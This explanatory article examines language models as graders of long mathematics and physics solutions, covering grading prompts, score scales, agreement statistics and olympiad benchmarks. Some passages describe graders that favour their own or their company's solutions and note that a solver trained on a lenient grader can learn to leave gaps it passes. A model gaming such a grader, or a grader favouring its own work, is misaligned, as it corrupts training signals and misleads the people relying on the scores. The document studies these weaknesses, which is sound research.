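# Language models as graders of long physics and mathematics solutions: reliability, choice of model and cost

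## What does it mean for a language model to grade a long solution?

A model grader is a language model that reads a problem and a worked solution and returns a score. Researchers also call it an "LLM-as-a-judge" or an "autograder". The solutions are free-form, meaning that a student or another AI system writes out a chain of steps or arguments instead of picking an option or entering a number. Grading such work used to require a person who knew the subject.

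Much automatic testing in mathematics and physics ignores the working and compares the final answer with a stored one. This is cheap and repeatable, but it can accept bad solutions and reject good ones. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a right answer supported by a bad argument. The problem asks for every strictly increasing function g, from the real numbers onto the real numbers, with g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. OpenAI's model o3 tried a straight line, g(x) = ax + b. Substitution gives a² = a + 20 and ab = 0, so a = 5 (the other root, −4, makes the function decrease) and b = 0. The model then stated that g(x) = 5x was the unique solution. This is correct, but o3 had ruled out only other straight lines, and the hard part of the problem is ruling out every other function. An olympiad marker would give this solution little or no credit,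 although an answer checker would accept it.

In the opposite case, a solver sets up a problem correctly but drops a factor of two halfway and ends with the wrong number. An answer checker gives this solution zero, the same score as a blank page. A proof has no final answer to compare, because the question ("Prove that ...") already states the conclusion.

Using language models as judges became common after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) used GPT-4 and other models to judge chatbot replies to 80 multi-turn questions. Much of that work concerned which of two replies was better, and even GPT-4 reached the same verdict in only about two-thirds of cases when the order of the replies was swapped. Grading a derivation is a different task, in which the model marks one solution at a time against a standard of correctness. In November 2025, Luong and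 colleagues released a large public test of this task, IMO-GradingBench, which contains 1,000 AI-written solutions to problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), each with a human mark.

### One grading call

A grading call is a single request to the model grader. Luong and colleagues published the full text of their request, which they ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) lightly adapted the benchmark's grading prompt for five newer models.

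The text by Luong and colleagues opens by casting the model as an expert IMO grader, asks for strictness, and describes in general terms what each score means. Then come the materials:

- the problem statement;
- a reference solution, which is a worked solution that the grader should presume correct but treat as only one valid approach;
- a marking scheme (or rubric), which lists what earns or loses points on this particular problem and overrides the general descriptions;
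- the candidate solution.

The reference solution and the marking scheme are optional. Grayzel supplied reference solutions but left out the problems' marking schemes. Luong and colleagues also tested blind grading, in which the grader receives only the problem and the candidate solution.

After the materials, the grader gets instructions to study the references, verify every step, watch for solutions that "pretend" to be correct, assess how much real progress the solver made, and only then choose a score. Its reply must contain the reasoning, followed by the score in the form "N out of 7" inside a fixed pair of tags. An ordinary program takes the number from the first such pair and ignores everything else, so if the grader writes a provisional score in the tags and later revises it, the program records the provisional one.

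Some replies contain no readable score. In Grayzel's runs this happened on the first attempt in under 2% of calls, either because a provider was limiting traffic or because the model's reasoning reached the limit of 32,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models produce text) before it gave a score. Grayzel re-ran those calls. Recording them as zeros would have penalised solutions for technical failures in the grading process.

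An invented mechanics problem illustrates the grader's task. A block starts from rest, slides 5 m down a 30° slope and continues along a level floor, losing no speed at the corner. The coefficient of friction is 0.2 throughout and g is 9.8 m/s². How far does the block travel along the floor? In the reference solution, the acceleration on the slope is a = g(sin 30° − 0.2 cos 30°) = 3.20 m/s². With L = 5 m, the speed v at the bottom satisfies v² = 2aL = 32.0 m²/s². Friction on the floor slows the block at 0.2g = 1.96 m/s², so it stops after v²/(2 × 1.96) = 8.2 m.

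The marking scheme has seven points and one extra rule. A solution loses a point at the step where an error occurs, but later steps that use the wrong value correctly still earn their points. Examiners call this rule "error carried forward".

| One point for | What the candidate wrote | Point |
|---|---|---|
| Normal force on the slope, mg cos 30° | Correct | 1 |
| Friction of 0.2 times that force, pointing up the slope | Correct | 1 |
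| Acceleration of 3.20 m/s² | Correct | 1 |
| v² = 2aL = 32.0 m²/s² | ½v² = aL, then "v² = aL = 16.0" | 0 |
| Deceleration of 1.96 m/s² on the floor | Correct | 1 |
| Stopping distance from v²/(2 × 1.96) | Right formula, with 16.0 in it | 1 |
| Final answer of 8.2 m | 4.1 m | 0 |

The total is 5 out of 7. To reach this score, the grader must notice the missing factor of two, then redo the rest of the calculation with 16.0 to confirm that 4.1 m follows and that there is no second mistake. A grader that only compared values with the reference solution would also mark the stopping distance wrong and award 4.

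Suppose another candidate makes the same kind of slip twice, writing v² = aL and then taking the stopping distance as v²/1.96. The two missing factors cancel and the answer comes out as 8.2 m, so an answer checker awards full marks. Under the scheme, this candidate loses the points for v² and for the stopping distance but, on a literal reading, keeps the point for the final answer, again scoring 5. A human examiner might well refuse that last point, and the grader has to decide because the scheme doesn't settle the matter.

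### Score scales

Olympiads mark each problem from 0 to 7. Luong and colleagues explain that a solution usually earns 5 to 7 if it is essentially right and 0 to 2 if it leaves the problem unsolved. Their grading prompt therefore allows only four marks: 7 for a complete and rigorous solution, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for partial progress and 0 for anything else.

The block solution's mark of 5 is not on the four-value scale. To compare outputs with human marks, Luong and colleagues group 4, 5 and 6 as "almost" correct and 1, 2 and 3 as "partial", so the matching output would be 6. This loses some precision. On IMO-GradingBench, even the best possible grader limited to the four values would differ from the human marks by 3.9% on average.

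Many studies then reduce the score to pass or fail. Grayzel sets the pass mark at 6, so a human who gives the block solution 5 fails it, while a model grader that spots the same slip but can only give 1 or 6 passes it by choosing 6. Grayzel counts such cases as errors by the grader. That is right if the pass mark is what matters, but some of the disagreement then comes from the scale, not from how the grader read the solution.

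Exam questions carry different totals, so it is natural to express each score as a fraction of full marks, which is 5/7 or about 0.71 for the block. Fractions let an analyst pool a 3-mark question with a 12-mark one, but they make a one-mark difference on the 3-mark question look like a large error. All of these scales except pass/fail allow partial credit, a score between zero and full marks for incomplete or flawed work.

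### What the scores are for

Benchmarks of AI systems are mainly concerned with average scores. Luong and colleagues compared 14 public models by having their model grader mark 60 proofs from each, 840 in total. Averaging over so many proofs partly cancels random mistakes, but it doesn't correct for consistently generous marking. The researchers still relied on human experts for their main results and recommended the model grader as a supplement.

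In a student exam, however, each mark belongs to one person, and a grader's average accuracy doesn't help a student whose valid but unusual method it rejects. The mark also has to be justifiable under the marking scheme if the student appeals.

The third use is as a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a solver produces many attempts, the grader scores them, and training makes the solver more likely to produce attempts like the high-scoring ones. If the grader regularly passes a certain kind of gap, the solver can learn to leave such gaps in its solutions. Grayzel points out that self-improving systems need a judgement each time they generate, criticise and revise, so the number of calls grows quickly. Similar loops can run without training. Luong and colleagues tested one by Huang and Yang (2025), in which Gemini 2.5 Pro checks its own solution and repairs the faults it finds. It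 submits the solution after five passed checks and gives up after ten failures in a row.

### Answers that a program can check

One alternative is to write problems whose final answers are so hard to reach by luck that checking the answer is nearly enough, as in CritPt, a physics benchmark of 71 research-style challenges. In *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) distrusted model graders because superficial features such as wording can sway them, and because the material may be too hard for the grader.

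Physics answers can often be guessed, because values like 0, 1/2 and π turn up whatever the details of the system. CritPt, written by 50 or more physicists, therefore requires answers that are hard to guess, such as decimals to several places, large integers and long formulas. In the one challenge published with its solution, the answer is the fidelity of a quantum state as a function of an error rate p, which equals 1 minus a ratio of two fifth-degree polynomials in p.

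The solver first works freely, then is told to copy its result into a code template without further reasoning. A script compares numbers within a tolerance set by the problem's author. It uses SymPy, a symbolic algebra library, to test whether formulas are equal, and runs test cases when the answer is a short program. An answer with several parts counts only if every part is right. The script does not check the derivation. Each challenge also has two to four simpler "checkpoint" questions, which show roughly where a solver gets stuck, but these are graded all-or-nothing too. Writing one full challenge took more than 40 hours of expert effort on average, so teachers are unlikely to use the method for routine exams.

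A program can also fail to recognise a right answer. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists re-examined answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong. On one of these, PHYBench, a model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), and the rule-based checker awarded 0 even though the stored answer, √6P/18, is equal. Across the three benchmarks built from public exercises, the physicists traced 148 of 152 audited failures to the checker or to a faulty question or reference answer, and the other four to the model. They audited only questions on which every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong, so the count can't be used to estimate how many wrong answers the checkers accepted.

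Their result on CritPt is the most striking and the hardest to interpret. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 32.3% on 70 challenges before the audit and 87.5% on the 54 that the auditors kept. With the wording of the problems unchanged, it scored 82.6% on 56 challenges. Ansari and colleagues conclude, probably correctly, that most of the gap comes from the evaluation. But the official answers are private, so the auditors derived their own, and they also replaced CritPt's script with a model grader that compared final answers. Errors in the official answers, correct answers that the script rejected and leniency in the new procedure could each account for part of the difference. The best score on the original questions is still only 35.7%, by Claude Fable 5.2, according to *All evaluations*, a page from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. CritPt has since been revised, and Artificial Analysis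 (2026) now includes a private 40-question subset of the revised version in its main index.

A model grader that only compares final answers is a sensible compromise. Luong and colleagues built one on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it disagreed with human graders on 9 of 800 answers. Such a grader can match "all real numbers except −4" to the same set written as a union of two intervals. But it would also pass o3's g(x) = 5x, because it doesn't check the reasoning behind an answer.

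### Formal proof checking

The other alternative checks every step. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough that a computer can verify the logic line by line. A human or another program must still confirm that the formal statement matches the intended one, but after that the verdict requires no judgement.

Until recently the obstacle was labour, because proofs written for people skip obvious steps and Lean needs all of them. AI agents now do much of that work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how a team of Claude agents produced a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long, and mathematicians had expected the project to take years. On October 26, 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a complete Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which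 lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the Lean version is 43.1 million lines long and took 24 days. Grayzel expected most proofs to need grading in natural language until formal checking could cover the breadth of research mathematics, and that coverage now looks much closer.

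Lean either accepts a finished proof or rejects it, so it still doesn't give partial marks. Someone writing a proof can put a placeholder in each gap and let Lean check the rest, but counting the placeholders can't replace a marking scheme, because a gap can be anything from a trivial step to the entire difficulty of the problem.

Translation into Lean can also repair the argument being examined. Axiom's team had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a problem in a published argument for one component, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and an alternative route around it. The classification still holds, but if the published argument were a candidate solution, someone would still have to decide how many points it deserved. A correct Lean proof by another route does not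 determine that score.

In physics, many of the marks go to decisions made before there is a theorem to prove. Ansari and colleagues name modelling, abstraction and the choice of assumptions as skills that physics demands beyond mathematics. Lean could confirm that the equations for the sliding block lead to 8.2 m, but if a solver entered friction pointing down the slope as a premise, Lean would also confirm 16.8 m. And before Lean can check a student's page, with its skipped lines and crossed-out first attempt, somebody has to work out what the student meant, which is a large part of marking it.

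## How is agreement between a model grader and human graders measured?

Researchers usually compare the model grader's scores with those of human experts on a validation sample, a set of solutions that both have scored. The result depends a lot on which measure of agreement they choose. When Grayzel tested five models on 200 olympiad proofs, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had the highest pass/fail agreement with the human markers (0.875) but the lowest rank correlation with them (0.623).

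Ten invented solutions, each marked out of 7, show how the common measures work.

| Solution | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Grader's score | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

In the formulas below, h is the human score on a solution and g is the grader's score. The pass mark is 6.

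| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | share of solutions with g = h | 0.4 |
| Mean absolute error | mean of g − h, ignoring minus signs | 0.9 |
| Score bias | mean of g − h | +0.9 |
| Pass/fail agreement | share of solutions with g and h on the same side of the pass mark | 0.9 |
| Cohen's kappa | (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | 0.78 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) | 1 − (mean of (g − h)² for the real pairs) / (the same mean over all possible pairs) | 0.90 |
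| Pearson correlation | covariance of g and h / product of their standard deviations | 0.95 |
| Spearman correlation | Pearson correlation of the ranks | 0.98 |

The grader awarded 41 marks in total where the humans awarded 32, even though most of these results look very good. This raised the mean score per solution from 3.2 to 4.1. If all ten solutions came from one AI system, its benchmark score would be 59% of full marks instead of 46%.

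### How far apart are the scores?

Exact agreement is the easiest measure to understand and the crudest. It treats a grader that gives 6 instead of 7 the same as one that gives 0 instead of 7. It also depends on the scale, since two graders will match more often on a four-level scale than on an eight-level one.

Mean absolute error accounts for the size of each mistake. Papers report it in marks or as a fraction of full marks (0.9 out of 7 is 13%), so readers have to check the units before comparing two studies. The average doesn't show whether the grader is generous or harsh.

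Score bias shows whether a grader is too generous or too harsh on average, but errors in opposite directions cancel. A grader that gives half the solutions three marks too many and the other half three too few has a bias of zero. In the earlier example, the bias equals the mean absolute error, which can happen only if every mistake goes the same way. Bias and mean absolute error are most useful together, and a good correlation can't replace either. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) sensibly counts a grader as well aligned with human raters only if QWK is near 1 and the mean bias is close to zero.

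### Pass or fail

Pass/fail agreement measures only whether the two graders' scores fall on the same side of the pass mark, which is 6 in the example. Only solution G counts as a disagreement, because the human gave it 5 and the model gave it 6. The scores for D, E and F differ by two marks each, but they count as agreement because both graders scored these solutions below 6.

Changing the pass mark changes the measured agreement, even when every score stays the same. At a pass mark of 4, the grader wrongly passes E and F, so agreement falls to 0.8 and kappa to 0.62. Published studies use different pass marks, even on the same benchmark. Grayzel passes a proof at 6, whereas Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, count only a 7 as correct in their main results.

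A single agreement figure also combines two kinds of mistake. The leniency rate is the share of solutions failed by humans that the model grader passes, here 1 of 7. The harshness rate is the share of solutions passed by humans that the model grader fails, here 0 of 3. Papers more often use the terms "false positive" and "false negative", but not always with the same meaning. Grayzel calls passing a flawed proof a false positive, while Naik and colleagues call it a false negative, apparently because they regard the error in the proof as the thing to detect.

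Papers also use different denominators for error rates. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) compares a model grader, Luna, with human experts on 600 university-level proofs, and reports 85.9% agreement, 8.7% false accepts and 18.1% false rejects. Luna checked each proof eight times and apparently accepted it only if no check found an error, which happened for 42.3% of proofs. The reported figures are consistent if 8.7% is the share of Luna's accepted proofs that humans rejected, and 18.1% is the share of its rejected proofs that humans accepted. By the definitions above, Luna's leniency rate is then about 7% and its harshness rate about 21%. An author deciding whether to trust an acceptance needs the 8.7% figure, while a student worried about losing marks for a valid proof would care more about the 21%.

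Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the example, humans pass 30% of the solutions and the grader passes 40%. If their verdicts were independent, both would pass a solution 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the time and both would fail it 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.54. The observed agreement is 0.90, which gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.78.

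### When most solutions fail

Correcting for chance matters because most attempts at hard problems fail. In Grayzel's 200-proof sample, a grader that failed every proof without reading it would agree with the humans 71.5% of the time. On the full benchmark of 1,000 proofs, the figure is 65.9%. Grayzel includes this baseline in the main results tables, with a kappa of 0. On the 200-proof sample, GPT-OSS-120B agrees with the humans 87.5% of the time, 16 points above the baseline, and has a kappa of 0.716.

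A bad grader can look mediocre if its agreement with human graders isn't compared with a baseline, such as the agreement from failing every solution. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, tested 13 models as graders on 292 AI-written proofs. Only 36% of the proofs were correct, so failing every one would have matched the human verdict 64% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did slightly worse than that, agreeing on 61.4%.

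*Reliability without Validity* (2026) calls the drop from raw agreement to kappa "kappa deflation". The drop is 0.12 in the ten-solution example and 0.23 (from 0.795 to 0.568) for Google's Gemma-4-31B in Grayzel's sample.

Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on the share of solutions that deserve to pass. A grader that passes 90% of good solutions and fails 90% of bad ones has a kappa of 0.80 if half the solutions are good. If only 5% are good, its kappa drops to 0.43, although the grader is no worse at telling good from bad. Kappas from an easy problem set and a hard one are therefore not directly comparable.

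Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the two success rates:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of human-passed solutions that the grader passes + share of human-failed solutions that the grader fails)

The imaginary grader scores 0.90 on both problem sets, and a grader that fails everything scores 0.5. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that researchers should choose graders by this measure when the aim is to compare AI systems. Their argument starts from what happens to a pass rate. Suppose a solver's true pass rate is x. The grader then reports

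y = (share of good solutions passed) × x + (leniency rate) × (1 − x).

The gap between two solvers' reported pass rates is the gap between their true pass rates multiplied by J, which is the share of good solutions the grader passes minus its leniency rate. This is Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, and balanced accuracy is (J + 1) / 2. For the imaginary grader, J is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If two solvers have true pass rates of 30% and 50%, their reported rates are 34% and 50%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16.

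The choice of measure can change which grader a team picks. In one case from safety testing, 8.3% of 1,000 replies broke the rules. Judge A caught 76% of these and cleared 85% of the harmless replies, while Judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. Judge B has the higher plain accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), but Judge A has the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). A judge that found no violations would have scored 0.917 on plain accuracy, higher than either.

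Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Selecting the judge by balanced accuracy found the one that best ranked the AI systems in 75.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy. The size of that advantage probably doesn't carry over to real graders, because the simulation drew each judge's success and error rates at random between 0 and 1, which makes about half the judges worse than chance.

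One argument against kappa is that it measures consistency between two labellers, when the goal is accuracy against a known truth. This is less convincing for long proofs, where the reference mark comes from another fallible reader. Balanced accuracy also gives leniency and harshness equal weight, but leniency may do more damage in a training signal, so it is better to report the rates of lenient and harsh errors separately.

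### Getting the order right

QWK extends kappa to scales with partial credit. It squares the difference between the two scores, so a difference of two marks counts four times as much as a difference of one. In the example, the mean squared difference between the paired scores is 1.5. Across all 100 possible pairings of a human score with a model score, it is 14.66, which is the value expected by chance. QWK is therefore 1 − 1.5/14.66 = 0.90.

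Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, cite a QWK of 0.70 as an acceptable minimum for automated scoring in general education, but caution that other fields have other requirements. The invented grader's QWK is 0.90, well above that minimum, even though its scores are 0.9 marks too high on average. Subtracting 0.9 from each score would remove the bias but raise QWK only to 0.95. A steady bias of this size hardly affects QWK when human scores run from 0 to 7.

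Pearson correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, whichever line that is. A grader that gave every solution one mark more than the human did would have a correlation of 1, as would one that gave half the human's mark. Spearman correlation first replaces the scores with ranks (tied solutions share the average of their ranks) and measures only how closely the two orders match. In the example, the grader never puts a worse solution above a better one, so only the ties keep Spearman below 1, and it reaches 0.98 even though six of the ten scores are wrong.

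Both correlations also depend on how much the human scores vary. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) gives an example from another task, deciding whether two database entries describe the same thing. Over all pairs of entries, three model judges had Spearman correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 with human scores. On the true matches alone, under one kind of prompt, the correlations were 0.23 to 0.41. The humans had given all the true matches high scores, and a narrow spread lowers a rank correlation by itself, though the judges might also have been biased on those pairs. In the ten-solution example, the grader gives a 7 to all three solutions that humans passed. Pearson and Spearman can't be calculated for those three, although the grader was always within one mark of the human score.

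The opposite mistake is to look only at the spread of marks and ignore their order. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, describe five essays with reference marks of 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. A marker who returns the same five marks in reverse order matches the mean and spread exactly, so the score bias is zero, but the Spearman correlation is −1. The mean absolute error is 4.8 marks, which would seem small if the essays were marked out of 100. A similar distribution of model and human marks is therefore very weak evidence that the model can tell good work from bad.

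### Averages over whole solvers

Many benchmark papers average each solver's marks over a set of problems, once with human marks and once with the model grader's, and report the correlation between the two lists of averages. Luong and colleagues did this for 14 AI systems on two sets of 30 proof problems and found Pearson correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 for their grader, which runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on single solutions in IMO-GradingBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right one of four quality categories only 44.3% of the time. The best model they tested, o3, was right 54.0% of the time. The categories are about equally common, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

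Part of the gap arises because the models graded blind in the single-solution test, whereas the grader in the solver comparison had reference solutions and marking schemes. Most of the rest comes from averaging, which lets errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a grader is typically two marks out on each proof, at random in either direction. Over 30 proofs, the error in the average shrinks to about 2/√30, or 0.37 marks. The 14 systems' human averages on the easier set ranged from 0.8 to 6.2 marks out of 7, so errors of that size would have little effect on the ranking.

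A solver-level correlation is the right evidence for a leaderboard, provided the solvers on it differ in score about as much as those in the test. It is weak evidence for ranking two systems that score 60% and 62%, and almost no evidence that one student's mark is right. It also doesn't reveal a bias that affects all solvers equally. A bias in favour of one solver's style is worse, because grading more problems won't average it out.

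### Asking the same grader twice

Naik and colleagues measured self-consistency, a model's agreement with itself, by giving it each proof three times with the same prompt and counting the share of proofs that got the same verdict every time. Small open models came within about 10 percentage points of the strongest models in balanced accuracy but were up to 25 points less consistent.

The rate at which a grader's repeated readings match depends on the number of readings. If a grader passes a borderline proof with probability 0.9 on each reading, two readings match 82% of the time and all three of three readings match 73% of the time. Studies that use different numbers of readings therefore can't be compared directly.

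High self-consistency also doesn't mean that a grader is right, since one that fails every solution is perfectly consistent. *Reliability without Validity* reports that, when models chose the better of two replies, some judges with a test-retest reliability above 0.95 still had a severe bias towards a reply because of its position. Inconsistency is still a useful warning, because if a grader gives the same proof a pass and a fail, at least one of the verdicts is wrong.

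### How well do human graders agree with each other?

All of these measures except self-consistency treat the human score as correct. Human graders also make mistakes, and the more they make, the less any comparison with their scores can show about the model's accuracy.

The largest check on olympiad-style proofs comes from the Open Proof Corpus, 5,062 AI-written proofs that Dekoninck and colleagues had 13 judges mark as correct or incorrect. The judges were former IMO contestants or had reached the last stages of their country's selection. Two judges independently marked about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If these proofs had the same pass rate as the whole corpus (43%), kappa was about 0.80.

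A perfect model grader would agree with a human judge more often than the 90.4% at which two human judges agree with each other. Suppose each judge errs independently with probability p. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so 0.904 = (1 − p)² + p², which gives p ≈ 5%. A grader that was always right would disagree with a judge only when the judge was wrong, so it would reach about 95% agreement. A model that reaches 90.4% is as good as one more human judge. In this study, GPT-5 reached 89.3% on a single reading and 90.8% when it took the majority of five.

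There are reasons for caution about the 5%. Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. Both judges may overlook a well-hidden error, and the proof then counts as an agreement, in which case the true error rate would be above 5%. For most of the project, the judges also saw a list of possible problems in each proof, written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which could have led them to the same mistakes. The researchers found no significant difference in how often judges agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts before and after the lists were introduced. The human figure also comes from all the double-marked proofs, not from the 292 on which the models were tested.

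Partial credit is harder to agree on. Ospanov and colleagues had two annotators mark 48 olympiad solutions containing planted errors on the 0–7 scale. The annotators gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one mark of each other 85% of the time. Their QWK was 0.76 and their Pearson correlation was 0.89. Their average marks were almost equal, so if both statistics were calculated over all 48 solutions together, the gap between 0.76 and 0.89 implies that one annotator used a much narrower range of marks than the other. The QWK is a rough estimate because it comes from only 48 solutions.

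Human graders often disagree on research-level mathematics, even when using a four-point scale. *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of problems written by professional mathematicians, compared 144 pairs of human judgements on AI-written answers, scored from 0 (no progress) to 3 (complete solution). The graders matched exactly in 56.2% of cases and came within one point in 89.6%, compared with the 62.5% expected if both chose scores at random. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was flawed, which matters most in a proof. Second graders sometimes marked a solution wrong because they didn't know that a theorem it cited exists. The benchmark's regular graders are experts on their own questions, so they are probably more reliable than these figures suggest.

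Human graders can disagree even when they share a marking scheme. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), two reviewers used the same detailed scheme on 171 answers and gave the same score to about 45% of them. Graders agree more often on simpler work. Yeadon and colleagues had three markers score 1,151 answers to school and textbook physics questions, most of them worth one or two marks. All three agreed on 76.7% of the answers, and two of the three agreed on another 20.5%.

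Researchers can make the human score more reliable by combining several opinions. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a set of university-level proofs, two independent experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that more than 40% of the solutions in ProofBench, a collection of competition proofs, were marked by two experts, who discussed any scores that differed by more than a point. A model grader can agree with this consensus more often than the individual experts agreed with each other.

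In *Seeing the Big Picture* (2025), two expert teachers marked 150 pieces of children's handwritten mathematics and agreed on about 76%, with a weighted kappa of 0.45. A third teacher then settled nearly all the disagreements, leaving only 10 to 20 items open to reasonable dispute. The paper concludes that a kappa of 0.45 to 0.50 may be near the best a model could achieve, but this seems too pessimistic, because a model that matched the settled marks on all the other items could score well above 0.50.

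Short physics essays are the extreme case of disagreement between human markers. Five experienced markers at Durham University independently scored 60 scripts out of 100, each script containing five essays of about 300 words. Yeadon and colleagues found an average Spearman correlation between pairs of markers of 0.054, so one marker's ranking of the scripts was almost unrelated to another's. The intraclass correlation, which measures how much of the variation in marks comes from differences between the scripts, was 0.035, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.11.

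The markers disagreed by an average of 6.84 marks on a 100-mark scale, which is large given that the marks had a standard deviation of only 6.1. If the marks followed a bell curve, two picked at random from different scripts would differ by about 6.9 on average.

On this task, a low error is very little evidence that a model grader agrees with human markers. After five models received example scripts with their human marks, their mean absolute errors against the average of the five markers fell to between 3.0 marks (DeepSeek-V3.2) and 5.9 (Claude Opus 4.5), but their rank agreement with the humans stayed close to zero. The five markers' scores were nearly unrelated, so their averages varied little between scripts, with a standard deviation of roughly 3 marks. A grader that gave every script the overall average mark, without reading any of them, would be off by only 2 or 3 marks on average.

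## How well do model graders agree with experts on mathematical proofs?

An early attempt to use language models to mark olympiad solutions failed. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had 11 AI models attempt each of the six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) four times. Two experts independently marked every solution out of 7. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 then marked the same work, each with a marking scheme, a verified solution and a sample evaluation. The table gives average totals out of 42 for five of the solvers. The last two rows cover all 11 and are calculated from the published averages.

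| Solver | Human experts | Claude 3.7 | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |
| Mean of all 11 solvers | 4.6 | 17.5 | 18.7 | 9.4 |
| Correlation with human totals | – | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

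o3-mini awarded its own solutions about 22 times as many points as the experts did. It also put QwQ first, although the experts had placed it near the bottom. Petrov and colleagues suspect that QwQ's simple attempts were easier for the grader to interpret. o4-mini was much closer to the experts but favoured its own company's models, giving their solutions 41.3% more points. It scored o1-pro above DeepSeek-R1, the experts' top solver.

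Graders have improved a lot since then. Later in 2025, GPT-5 agreed with human judges on about 90% of the proofs in the Open Proof Corpus, roughly as often as two judges agreed with each other. The best solver in the USAMO test earned 30% of the marks, so a grader could have done well there just by marking harshly. Solvers have since improved too, and graders now face more proofs that are nearly right.

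### Google's olympiad grader

Luong and colleagues' grader, ProofAutoGrader, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro with a reference solution and a marking scheme for each of the 60 problems in their benchmark, IMO-ProofBench. Half the problems form a basic set, which goes up to medium IMO difficulty, and the other half form an advanced set, which simulates complete IMO papers. Across 14 AI systems, the grader's scores had a correlation with average human scores of 0.96 on the basic set and 0.93 on the advanced set.

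The correlation of 0.93 depends heavily on one of the 14 systems. Google's own gold-medal model, Gemini Deep Think, earned 65.7% of the marks on the advanced problems, while the runner-up earned 37.6% and the other 12 each earned less than 25%. A grader that gave Deep Think a high score and the other 13 systems the same low score would reach a correlation of 0.81.

Luong and colleagues also ran the grader on 170 internal systems from their preparation for the 2025 IMO, and the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87. They don't explain the drop. A single outlier matters much less among 170 systems, so 0.87 is probably the better guide to how well the grader ranks similar systems.

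They also compared the two sets of marks for each of the 840 proofs by the 14 systems. The most common confusion was between "incorrect" (0 marks) and "partial" (1 to 3). This hardly affects a leaderboard, because the grader's scores for these categories are 0 and 1, but it determines whether a student gets any marks for an attempt.

ProofAutoGrader tends to be generous overall, but it makes serious mistakes in both directions. One problem asks for a proof that x² + y² + z² + t² ≥ xyzt for positive numbers with 2(x + y + z + t) ≥ xyzt. A solver combined this condition with the standard inequality x + y + z + t ≥ 4(xyzt)^¼ and concluded that 8(xyzt)^¼ ≥ xyzt. That doesn't follow, because both quantities can be at most 2(x + y + z + t) whichever of them is larger. With x = 20 and y = z = t = 1, the condition holds (46 ≥ 20), but the conclusion would require 16.9 ≥ 20. The human expert gave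 the proof 0, while the grader checked the step and accepted it.

In the opposite case, a solver took an unexpected approach to a geometry problem but left a necessary condition out of the main lemma. Once the condition is added, the lemma is easy to prove and the rest of the solution works. The human gave the solution 6, while the model grader gave it 0 and called the argument "fundamentally flawed". Because of errors like these, Luong and colleagues recommend keeping human verification wherever individual marks have to be right.

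IMO-GradingBench came out of the same preparation. The researchers selected 1,000 expert-marked solutions by internal models to the advanced problems, so that the four quality categories were about equally common. The benchmark therefore has a larger share of in-between cases than real olympiads, where marks cluster near the top and bottom.

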